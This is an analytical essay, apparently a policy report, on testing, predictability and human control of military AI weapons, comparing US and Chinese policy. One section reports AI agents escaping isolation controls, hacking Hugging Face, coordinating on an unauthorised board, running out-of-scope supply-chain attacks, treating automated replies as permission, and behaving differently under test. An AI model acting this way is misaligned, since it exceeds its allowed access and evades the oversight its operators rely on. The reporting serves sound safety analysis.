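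Failure rates measured on a test range do not account for an enemy who deliberately looks for conditions that cause failures. If one pattern of netting makes the drone mistake a launcher for a barn, he will put that netting on every launcher he has. A pattern that appeared once in a million test scenes can then appear on every flight. He might also disguise a launcher as an ambulance, so that the army retrains its drone in a way that endangers real ambulances.

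Updating a program weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If the army retrains the recognition program each month and treats every version as new, it needs 3,000 clean flights a month, or about 100 a day. Engineers can rerun earlier tests automatically to catch the return of known faults, but the new version may have faults that nobody has thought to test for. According to the 2024 manual, even training on the same data several times can produce different models. Directive 3000.09 contains a conflict, since fast reprogramming lets engineers correct bad behaviour but leaves less time to test the correction.

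Some systems keep learning after deployment, so their test results apply only to the version that was tested. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but disastrous in a desert. Such a system can also gradually lose its original training for rare but important situations.

Testing a single drone reveals little about how drones that share sightings will affect one another, and a group of fifty contains 1,225 pairs. If one drone mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher and the others treat its report as confirmation, a single error could set off several attacks. According to the guidebook, integration tests are necessary but cannot be relied on to detect every such effect.

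### Partial remedies

Simulation lets testers run the drone's software through trillions of scenes, but fast computers can manage this only because the simulator leaves things out. Clean runs in the simulator therefore may not show how the software will perform in the field. The guidebook recommends alternating simulated and live tests. Testers use simulations to find the most informative conditions, then fly a few expensive live trials in them. If the results disagree, the simulator is usually at fault, so engineers correct it and repeat the runs. This method works well where live trials are possible, but the army can't run them on an enemy's launcher in an enemy's forest and has to depend on intelligence about both.

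In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. The manual requires live-fire testing to include several methods of attack on AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker misleads the finished model. Red teams can find weaknesses that random trials would almost always miss, but their results do not give a failure rate because they deliberately choose difficult cases. Even if a red team finds no weaknesses, a more inventive enemy may find some.

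A run-time monitor is a small conventional program that checks a learned controller while it works and can overrule it. When the recognition program proposes an attack, the drone's monitor might check four things before allowing the dive:

1. Is the target inside the operator's map box?
2. Does the mission still have time left?
3. Has the operator refrained from sending an abort signal?
4. Is the drone's navigation working properly?

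If any check fails, the monitor blocks the attack and sends the drone to a safe area. Engineers wrote the monitor's rules explicitly, so testers can verify it much more thoroughly than the recognition program. Suppose the learned part proposes an attack outside the box once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor misses one such proposal in 1,000. If those failures are independent, an attack outside the box should happen about once in a million flights.

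This is probably the most promising remedy for weapons that need to stay within simple limits. The guidebook would allow weaker evidence about the learned part if the system has a validated monitor. But that makes sense only for dangers the monitor can detect. It can compare coordinates, but to check whether the vehicle in the box is a fuel tanker, it would need its own recognition program, with the same problems. The learned part and the monitor may also fail together. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals could make both programs place a target inside the box when it is outside. The system also needs a safe alternative when the monitor detects a problem. A drone can break off and fly away, but a gun that defends a ship against missiles endangers the crew if it holds its fire. The guidebook adds that engineers find it hard to define the safe limits, and that a monitor takes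 computing power and needs its own tests.

An army can also restrict where it uses the drone. Under what the guidebook calls task-based certification, it could approve the drone for open desert in daylight, then approve it for other conditions as evidence comes in. This brings the conditions of war closer to those of the test, as the arithmetic requires. But soldiers find new uses for weapons. According to the guidebook, the Pentagon developed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. Human operators could adapt their own technique, but someone has to test an autonomous weapon before it is put to a new use. And if the enemy learns that the drone is approved only for deserts, he will move his launchers into the woods.

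None of these methods has become standard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for AI as "still emerging", and the memorandum in which Trump ordered the new directive also calls for standard test methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Through testing, a military can find many faults before its enemy does and make strong claims about simple limits on a weapon's behaviour. But the evidence about how often a weapon that uses machine learning will pick the wrong target in a future war will usually be much weaker than one would expect from the number of test flights.

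### Practices that American and Chinese experts share

Specialists from rival countries seem to agree about what good testing looks like. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) sets out 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts accepted after nearly two years of track 2 talks, in which participants did not represent their governments.

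Most of the practices are technical and would be familiar to a Pentagon tester. They include testing under realistic conditions, checking simulations, testing the whole system as well as its parts, and looking for new hazards before using a system somewhere new. The agreement is good evidence that the two countries' experts can understand each other when they discuss testing, but weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces do, since the experts could not commit those forces to anything.

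A smaller group of practices concerns what governments could share. The longer wording in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (the letters stand for test, evaluation, verification and validation) suggests that states consider publishing:

- their documentation standards, and their policy and doctrine for designing military AI;
- the criteria that decide how rigorously they test safety-critical parts;
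- the criteria by which they judge how severe an accident could be;
- their procedures for legal review and for assessing AI risks across connected systems.

It also proposes standards for investigating serious incidents during exercises or operations. Governments would decide which incidents require an investigation, whether investigations can cross national borders, how investigators handle classified information, and how much to disclose afterwards. It also encourages governments to share lessons about testing and consider which practices could become politically or legally binding.

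Nearly everything on the list for publication describes procedures and leaves out results. If China learned that the United States requires 3,000 clean flights for a drone of this type, it would know that the Americans take the problem seriously. But to judge the risk to its own forces, it would want to know where those flights took place and what went wrong in earlier ones. Those details would also help it hide its launchers.

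The experts went further than the Pentagon in one respect, agreeing that states should follow the precautionary principle and respond to unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience with military AI. They also wanted testers to confirm that errors by generative AI in weapon control and critical decision support remain negligible. The Pentagon's manual, which took effect the same month, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

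## Predictable behaviour, and predictable to whom

Pentagon testers check how well a crew can predict its own drone's actions, but they don't want to help the enemy predict them. The argument for cooperation uses "predictable" in both senses. Premise 1, that a military benefits from predictable AI, is about what its own crews can predict, while Premise 3, that each side is safer when the other's AI is predictable, is about what a rival can predict. A military could therefore make its AI as predictable to its own crews as it wants without making it predictable to its rival.

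### Rare failures and unexplained ones

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) study of predictability in military AI, says that AI should do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. A later UNIDIR summary, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), adds that nobody can measure predictability and intelligibility once and for all, because they depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved understand the system.

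Predictability differs from reliability. Suppose that one drone always fails in fog, and only then, and would meet fog on one flight in 100, while another fails on one flight in 1,000 for unknown reasons. The second drone fails a tenth as often, but a crew that knows about the first drone's weakness can avoid failures by not flying it in fog. Over 5,000 planned flights, that crew would cancel about 50 and have no failures, while the other crew would have about five that it could not prevent. UNIDIR (2021) uses the term "known unknowns" for failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". An enemy who learns about the first drone's weakness can also exploit it by moving launchers in fog.

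A system can also be predictable without being explainable. After a thousand trials, a crew might know that a recognition program always picks the largest vehicle in view, although no engineer can say why. The reverse is also possible. Investigators might establish exactly why a drone attacked a fuel tanker, even though nobody would have predicted it. Their explanation may help a rival government decide whether the attack was deliberate. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that a state could more credibly blame an incident on a malfunction if it had disclosed the fault in advance, though the disclosure would also help an enemy.

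An army can predict its weapon's behaviour better than the enemy can only if it knows something the enemy doesn't. Cryptographers assume that the enemy has a copy of their machine, and they keep only the key secret. A drone's equivalent of the key is the route, operating area and target list that the crew loads before launch. If the enemy's uncertainty comes from those settings, a captured drone reveals little about later flights. Machine learning weakens this protection because an enemy can test a captured drone's recognition program on millions of pictures, and may learn to predict its mistakes better than the drone's own crew can.

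### A decoy, a battery and a patrol vessel

How far the two sides' wishes conflict depends on the system. They conflict almost completely over a decoy drone, which imitates an armed one on radar. In an attack by 5 armed drones and 15 decoys, a defender with 10 interceptors that never miss would shoot down 2.5 armed drones on average if he couldn't tell them from the decoys, and all 5 if he could. The attacker's own pilots and gunners need to know which drones are decoys and where they will fly, and all of that knowledge would help the defender.

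Even with decoys, rivals want the same thing in peacetime. A decoy that imitates a bomber well and strays over a border may provoke the same response as a bomber. Its owner wants to deceive the defender in a war but gains nothing by doing so during an exercise.

An air-defence battery is a more mixed case, because some information about it must stay secret and some is better made public. Friendly pilots must know which corridor is safe and which signals identify them, but an enemy with the same information would fly down the corridor. If a government announces that the battery fires only at aircraft within 30 kilometres of a base, however, foreign patrols and airliners know where not to go, which is what the defenders want as well. The announcement also lets a spy plane circle safely at 31 kilometres, but in peacetime the defenders lose little by this, since they probably had no intention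 of shooting at it there.

Rival navies usually both want an uncrewed patrol vessel in disputed waters to keep a predictable course and speed, because neither benefits from a collision. Their interests diverge when someone interferes with the vessel. If a rival knows that it never fires, he can tow it away. If he knows that it fires at anything within 50 metres, he can send a fishing boat inside that distance and film the vessel firing on it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed system to learn its programming from the reaction. The owner therefore has reason to make routine behaviour obvious and keep the response to an attack uncertain. That uncertainty may discourage seizure, but it could also lead a captain who guesses wrongly to come too close.

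### Features that bound behaviour

Designers can make a weapon easier to predict by narrowing what it can do. This helps the weapon's own side even if no one understands the recognition program, but it makes the weapon less effective in combat and usually gives the enemy something to exploit.

A limit on area keeps the weapon inside a box on the map. The older the army's intelligence, the larger the box must be to cover everywhere the target could have gone. A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres half an hour after its last sighting, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 5,030 square kilometres, four times as large, and holds many more vehicles that might resemble a launcher. The commander must either accept a large box or let some launchers escape. An enemy who learns where the boundary lies can park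 just beyond it, or try to shift it with false satellite signals.

Disclosing time limits helps the enemy less. He can wait for the drone to leave, but he can already estimate how long it stays from the size of its fuel tank. With a time limit, the commander needs more drones to watch the same road all day, but each drone attacks before the situation its crew studied has changed too much.

A weapon restricted to one type of target, such as radars, will ignore a command vehicle parked next to one. The radar's crew can escape attack by switching it off, although this still benefits the attacker, whose aircraft can then fly past unseen. A nastier countermeasure is to put a cheap transmitter with the right signal on the roof of a school. The weapon would attack the transmitter, as both its designers and the enemy would expect. Predictability by itself therefore does not prevent unintended engagements,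 and an enemy can use it to cause them.

The designers must also decide what a remotely operated system does when it loses contact with its operator.

| Default action | Cost in combat | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Jamming ends the mission | Jam the link and follow the drone home |
| Circle and wait | The drone burns fuel and may achieve nothing | Shoot it down while it circles |
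| Land or stop | The army may lose the drone | Collect it and study it |
| Continue the mission | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack | Cut the link, then set out false targets |

In peacetime, a rival would presumably prefer any of these to the last. But CNAS expects each side to attack the other's communications in a war, which would make some autonomy necessary, and thinks that large-scale combat would probably end any self-imposed limits. A military could choose a cautious default for patrols and a bolder one for war, but an observer on a nearby ship could not tell which was active. The observer's own side might also switch the craft from remote control to autonomy by jamming it. CNAS therefore recommends that the two countries agree not to blind each other's uncrewed craft or interfere with their control links.

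Self-deactivation limits how long a weapon stays dangerous. A munition that finds no target might disarm itself after two hours, so that it does not explode when a tractor later drives over it. The army loses a munition that could have been useful an hour later, and the mechanism sometimes fails. If it fails once in 100 times, about 50 of every 5,000 unused munitions will stay live. The enemy can also take a disarmed weapon apart to study its design, or try to trigger the mechanism early with a false signal. Self-destruction keeps the design secret but is more dangerous to people underneath.

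Finally, operators may be able to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour, as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asks of states. This requires a working link, whose transmissions can reveal where the drone or its operator is. An enemy also has a strong reason to forge a stop signal, especially if one signal grounds the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own code limits the damage but makes recalling the whole fleet slower. Spazian and colleagues warn that safeguards in general can create new risks by making a system more complex or its operators less watchful.

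### Whether AI agents stay within their limits

A map box works partly because the recognition program cannot edit it. Limits are less certain to hold for AI agents, which use a general-purpose model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These limits are often written instructions, and a capable agent may also find a way around technical barriers.

During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models, which were running under reduced safeguards, acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a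 research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its assignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

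GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in other cases the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A commander would want to know about both behaviours before giving such an agent an operating area described in words.

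OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round. In a test it built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards went beyond it in 48 per cent of cases, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Both results can be correct, because the tests looked for different behaviour. But anyone using OpenAI's result to forecast AISI's would have picked the wrong model as safer. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

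Some models may also behave differently when they notice signs of a test, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. The problem may be growing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Any estimate of a failure rate from clean test runs assumes that the system does not react to being tested.

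How much of this applies to armed forces depends on which systems they use. A loitering munition with a narrow recognition program cannot open a false account or argue with a security reviewer. AISI also ran its tests in a simulation, without the safeguards that OpenAI normally applies. Shoker and colleagues consider civilian institutes' work a useful template for evaluating models, but do not expect it to set norms for how militaries behave towards one another.

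For military cyber units, however, AISI's conditions may be more realistic than those of ordinary commercial use. A unit that wants an agent to attack enemy networks would presumably remove the filters that block such attacks. The enemy would also try to lure the agent out of scope, which neither set of figures accounts for. The civilian results therefore give good reason to doubt that a general-purpose agent will stay within limits just because its instructions state them, though they are poor evidence about the drone in the earlier examples.

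### What a rival could be offered

An army should be careful about promising a rival behaviour that it cannot enforce on its own systems, or that the rival cannot observe. CNAS lists what an outsider can probably check about an uncrewed craft: its position and motion, its lights and markings, what it broadcasts, whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters and, for some craft, whether it carries weapons. An outsider cannot readily check whether the craft is autonomous, how many others are nearby, or what it is programmed to do if attacked.

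The patrol vessel's owner can promise that it will keep to a declared area, give way under the ordinary rules of the sea and show standard lights, without revealing how the vessel would fight. The air-defence battery's owner can publish the outer edge of the defended area, and the decoy's owner can give notice of exercises. These promises make peacetime behaviour easier to predict, and either side could withdraw them before a war.

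CNAS also recommends some way to signal that a craft is out of control. The signal would help a nearby captain interpret a sudden turn towards his ship. It would also show him that the craft is easy to seize, and a government that had rammed a ship on purpose could use the signal as an excuse.

Visible rules have a mixed record even for crewed ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions between the American and Soviet navies, but Soviet ships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Chinese warships have made dangerous approaches despite a memorandum with the United States that should rule them out. Rules make a rival's behaviour easier to predict mainly when the rival wants to avoid trouble.

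It is much harder to make the patrol vessel's response to an attempted seizure predictable to a rival captain, who would probably like to know that more than anything else about the vessel. A pledge that it will never fire first would meet the same scepticism as the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because outsiders could not inspect the programming. A captain who did believe the pledge could tow the vessel away without expecting to be fired on.

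## Human control in official US and Chinese policy

The American and Chinese governments both promise that people will stay in charge of AI weapons, most recently in the understanding that Bessent described after the November 2026 summit. Premise 4, that the two can cooperate without either conceding anything, depends on whether this promise rules out the same weapons in both countries. A weapon can meet either country's standard and fail the other's, because the American standard concerns human judgement about the use of force, while Chinese statements mostly concern whether people control the machine and can stop it.

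### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this includes commanders, the judgement can come from an officer who planned the mission the day before. The wording also covers the use of force in general. Nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each engagement, and such a requirement would conflict with its process for approving autonomous weapons.

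The Department of Defense gives the standard some content through other requirements:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator.
- The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions it will perform and which are left to them.
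- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.
- The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise the right level of judgement.

Just Security notes that the standard of an "appropriate" level of human judgment has no formal or agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the UN called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. That is a reasonable defence. A crew under missile attack has seconds to act, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb may have weeks, so requiring the same human involvement from both would make little sense. But the flexibility makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

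The directive sorts weapons into categories by what the operator selects:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track targets, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
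- An autonomous weapon is any that meets the definition given earlier, whether or not an operator can override it.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on what "specific target group" means. The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator who sends a missile at a column that a scout has just reported is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sets it to attack any tank of that model is using an autonomous one. Some homing missiles choose their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how many other vehicles are near the target.

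Some weapons already used in combat are hard to place in these categories. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Just Security reports that operators selected the target groups on their screens, but that the drones could continue after losing the radio signal, rank targets and detonate by themselves. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously in Libya, where it reportedly attacked retreating forces without a data link, but STM disputes this.

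The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network therefore falls outside it, as does software that only recommends targets.

As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that Trump ordered in June, although the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify when the correction must happen. An army that reviews footage of a mistaken strike and retrains the drone's software has arguably taken corrective action, even if nobody could have stopped the drone during the strike.

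### The Chinese position

China set out its best-known definition in April 2018, in a paper for talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. As *China's position on autonomous weapons* summarises it, a lethal autonomous weapon has five features:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
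2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon meets the definition only if it has all five characteristics. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, calls the definition very narrow. Probably no weapon in service meets it, and it is hard to see why any commander would want one that did, since a machine that kills regardless of target and can't be switched off would endanger the army that launched it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. In the terms of the earlier model, d is close to zero for a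 ban on such weapons, because a country that gives them up alone gives its rival no significant advantage, so both sides would keep the ban without an agreement.

The narrow definition let China take a stricter position than the United States without giving up much. Days after the paper appeared, the Chinese delegation called for a ban, which the paper had not supported. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a treaty, asked the delegation what it meant, the delegates said China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. At the same meeting, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected any negotiation of new law.

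Later Chinese texts are broader. In its *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2021, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and keep humans ultimately responsible. It also warned major powers against seeking absolute military advantage through AI. In 2022 it used the five features from 2018 to describe a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous if they stayed under human control, complied with the law of war, and people could suspend them.

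In a November paper, China (2025) still referred other governments to the 2021 position and called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a rule it opposes.

Chinese officers have since gone a little further in their spoken remarks. Meng Xiangqing led the Chinese delegation to the May 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. According to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, he said that humans must make the final decision over weapon systems, and that China opposes both the development and the use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. The 2018 delegation had specifically left out development. The difference is important if Meng intended it, but an answer to a question at a conference is weak evidence of a policy change. He added that China supports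 a binding treaty "when conditions are mature", which allows Beijing to withhold support by saying that they are not.

China does not appear to have published an internal rulebook comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its public texts are addressed to other governments and describe what states should do, and none names a Chinese official who must sign before the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can field an autonomous weapon. The PLA may well have such rules and keep them secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence of how carefully it treats these weapons. But an American negotiator can't ask whether a drone went through a Chinese procedure if he doesn't know the procedure exists, while his Chinese counterpart can at least read the American one.

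### What "controllable" means in Chinese

Translators usually render the Chinese word *kekong* as "controllable". English versions of Chinese papers also use "manageable", probably for the same word. "Human control" is *renlei kongzhi*. The two Chinese terms share a root but differ in roughly the same way as the English ones. *Kekong* means that somebody could control the machine, while *kongzhi* is the control itself. A drone with a working stop button and nobody at the console is *kekong* but arguably not under human control.

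Chinese officials also use *kekong* in industrial policy, where they pair it with *zizhu*, "self-reliant", to describe technology that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with. A Chinese officer who calls for controllable military AI may therefore partly mean AI that runs on Chinese chips. Trump's memorandum addresses the same worry by requiring agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The two governments could sign a statement calling for controllable AI while each was thinking, at least in part, about protecting its systems from the other.

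Neither Chinese term specifies when a person must exercise control. The "final decision" that Meng wanted to reserve for humans could be the decision to fire at one vehicle, to launch the drone or to start the operation. In 2018, China called other parties' terms "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" too general and asked for clarification. That criticism was reasonable, but it largely applies to China's own terms too.

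### The two policies compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon | Papers for UN talks and statements by officials |
| Central idea | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Human control, with the final decision in human hands |
| Who exercises it | Commanders and operators | "Humans", with no rank or role given |
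| Weapons covered | Armed autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, except mines and cyber capabilities | In 2018, lethal weapons with all five features; later, weapon systems more broadly |
| Human approval of each attack | No such requirement | Unclear |
| Ability to stop the weapon | Some provision for deactivation, but no general duty to make weapons recallable in flight | The 2021 text says people should be able to suspend it at any time |
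| New treaty | Rejected negotiations in 2018 | Favoured a ban on use in 2018; in 2026, a binding treaty "when conditions are mature" |
| Published approval procedure | Senior review before development and again before fielding, with exceptions | Apparently none |

### Four hard cases

The drone from the earlier sections, which circles over a chosen area and attacks any missile launcher it finds, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because no person selects the particular launcher. It needs senior approval, which it can get, since reviewers may decide that an officer exercised enough judgement by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target.

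The drone also falls outside the 2018 Chinese definition, because it tries to tell launchers from other vehicles. It probably satisfies the 2021 text if its operator can call it off by radio, but it fails if it flies without a link, because nobody can suspend it. Autonomous weapons without a link may already be in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

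A ship's defence system in automatic mode is a much easier case. The crew switches it on when they expect an attack, and it fires at incoming objects whose speed and course match a missile's. A missile that radar detects 15 kilometres away reaches the ship in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 17 seconds at three times that speed. The Pentagon treats the system as operator-supervised and exempts it from senior review as long as it targets only objects. The captain exercises most of the judgement in deciding to switch it on. The system also satisfies the Chinese texts, since the crew can switch it off. Chinese warships carry automatic guns for the same purpose, so Meng's "final decision" presumably does not mean the decision to fire each burst. The two policies therefore agree on machines that both navies already own.

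Suppose a program recommends 200 buildings as targets, an officer approves each in about five seconds, and aircraft destroy them with ordinary guided bombs. The directive does not cover the program, because it isn't a weapon, and the bombs are semi-autonomous at most, because they did not select their own targets. Other American rules still apply, including the law of war and the targeting doctrine of 2026. The operation meets the Chinese standard because a human made the final decision, though in seconds. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would also seem to permit the operation, since it requires only human involvement. This case may involve less human judgement than either of the others, yet it passes every test more easily. Meng did mention the subject, describing the growing role of large models in wartime decisions as one sign of a dangerous trend.

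The remaining case is a swarm that nobody can recall. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches drones at a particular formation of tanks, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because an operator has selected a specific group of targets, so it needs no senior review. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not say whether the drones may then hunt them individually. To do so, they would have to distinguish the formation's tanks from those of other units, which look much the same. The swarm has arguably become autonomous in flight, when it can no longer be called back.

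The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This can't mean that an operator must be able to recall every weapon in flight, because the directive also accepts fire-and-forget missiles. China's 2021 text has a similar problem. If "at any time" is taken literally, the text would forbid the swarm, but also many ordinary missiles in the PLA's stocks. In practice China must either read the phrase loosely or exclude such missiles from the weapons it meant the text to cover.

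Two hypothetical weapons show most clearly how the two standards differ. One is a munition with no radio, which can attack only launchers, within five square kilometres and for 20 minutes, after staff have studied the area for a week. The other is a patrol drone that roams a whole strait for days and picks its own targets, while an operator on shore can halt it at any time. American reviewers could approve the munition because people made the important choices beforehand, and they might well reject the drone because it has no comparable limits on time and area. The drone fits the 2021 Chinese text better than the munition does, because people can suspend it after launch. If both governments promised "human control over the use of force", each could field the weapon that met its own standard and accuse the other of breaking the promise.

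### When a person approves but does not decide

The target list shows that a formal human role can have very little effect. The most obvious reason is lack of time. Homeland Security News Wire cites a claim by US Central Command that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 operation against Iran, with help from AI. That averages about one every 86 seconds, which gives an idea of the pace officers may have to match. Each approval may have taken longer, since 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war.

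More time would not prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment in which 80 students watched a set of gauges in a simulated flight task and had to respond to certain readings. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. The students knew that the gauges were always right.

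When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time even though their gauges contradicted it, and they would have done better on those events without the aid.

Students in a laboratory have less training than officers and little at stake, so the percentages would not carry over to a military headquarters. Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it a little. Those who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among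 the best informed. Good training for operators, which the Pentagon requires for weapons, may therefore help, but a short course might conceivably increase overreliance.

The students could look at the gauges, but an officer who sees only a label on a screen, such as "launcher, 94 per cent", has nothing to compare it with, and an extra hour would not help him. To exercise judgement, he needs evidence from outside the program, perhaps the original image or a report from another sensor, and enough knowledge of the program to guess when it might be wrong.

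Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If officers who spend ten minutes on each target catch 90 per cent of the errors, five wrong targets get through. If officers who spend ten seconds catch 20 per cent, 40 do. These catch rates are made up, but checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each does take about 167 hours of work, or seven officers on duty at all times for one day. For targets that stay put, a military that wants careful checking can probably spare the officers. For launchers that move every half hour, the ten-minute delay may matter more than the number of officers needed.

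An army could also test whether its officers check a program's recommendations before approving them, by slipping known false targets into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Approval rates alone cannot show this, because an officer who approves 999 recommendations out of 1,000 may have an excellent program or may have stopped looking. An army would have its own reason to run the test, since strikes on wrong targets waste bombs. It could also describe the method to a rival without revealing how the program recognises targets, though the rival would have to take the results on trust.

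### Deliberate ambiguity or enough overlap

Both governments may keep their language vague on purpose, which could explain the gap between their policies. China's 2018 definition leaves out almost everything the PLA might want to build, and the ban China supported covered using these weapons but not making them. The United States has also avoided precise terms. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the same UN talks, proposed identifying characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The United States has never said what level of oversight would be appropriate, so the accusation is hard to prove or refute.

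On a more hopeful reading, the two governments' positions already overlap. Neither defends a weapon that attacks anything it meets and that nobody can stop, and both accept automatic defences for ships. Xiao wants the two countries to discuss how to maintain human control, and notes that each cosponsored UN resolutions on AI in 2024. Officials also share at least some of the underlying worry. *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in November 2026 that AI and uncrewed systems could help keep the peace or drive conflicts to escalate. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that, with global rules stalled, the head of UNIDIR has called for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

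Both readings can be true, since rivals can often agree only on vague wording. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons could do without a definition of control because everybody knows roughly what a decision to use a nuclear weapon is, and a government makes very few of them. Conventional war involves thousands of decisions to use force, many of them spread over planners, crews and software, so the same sentence is much less informative when applied to it.

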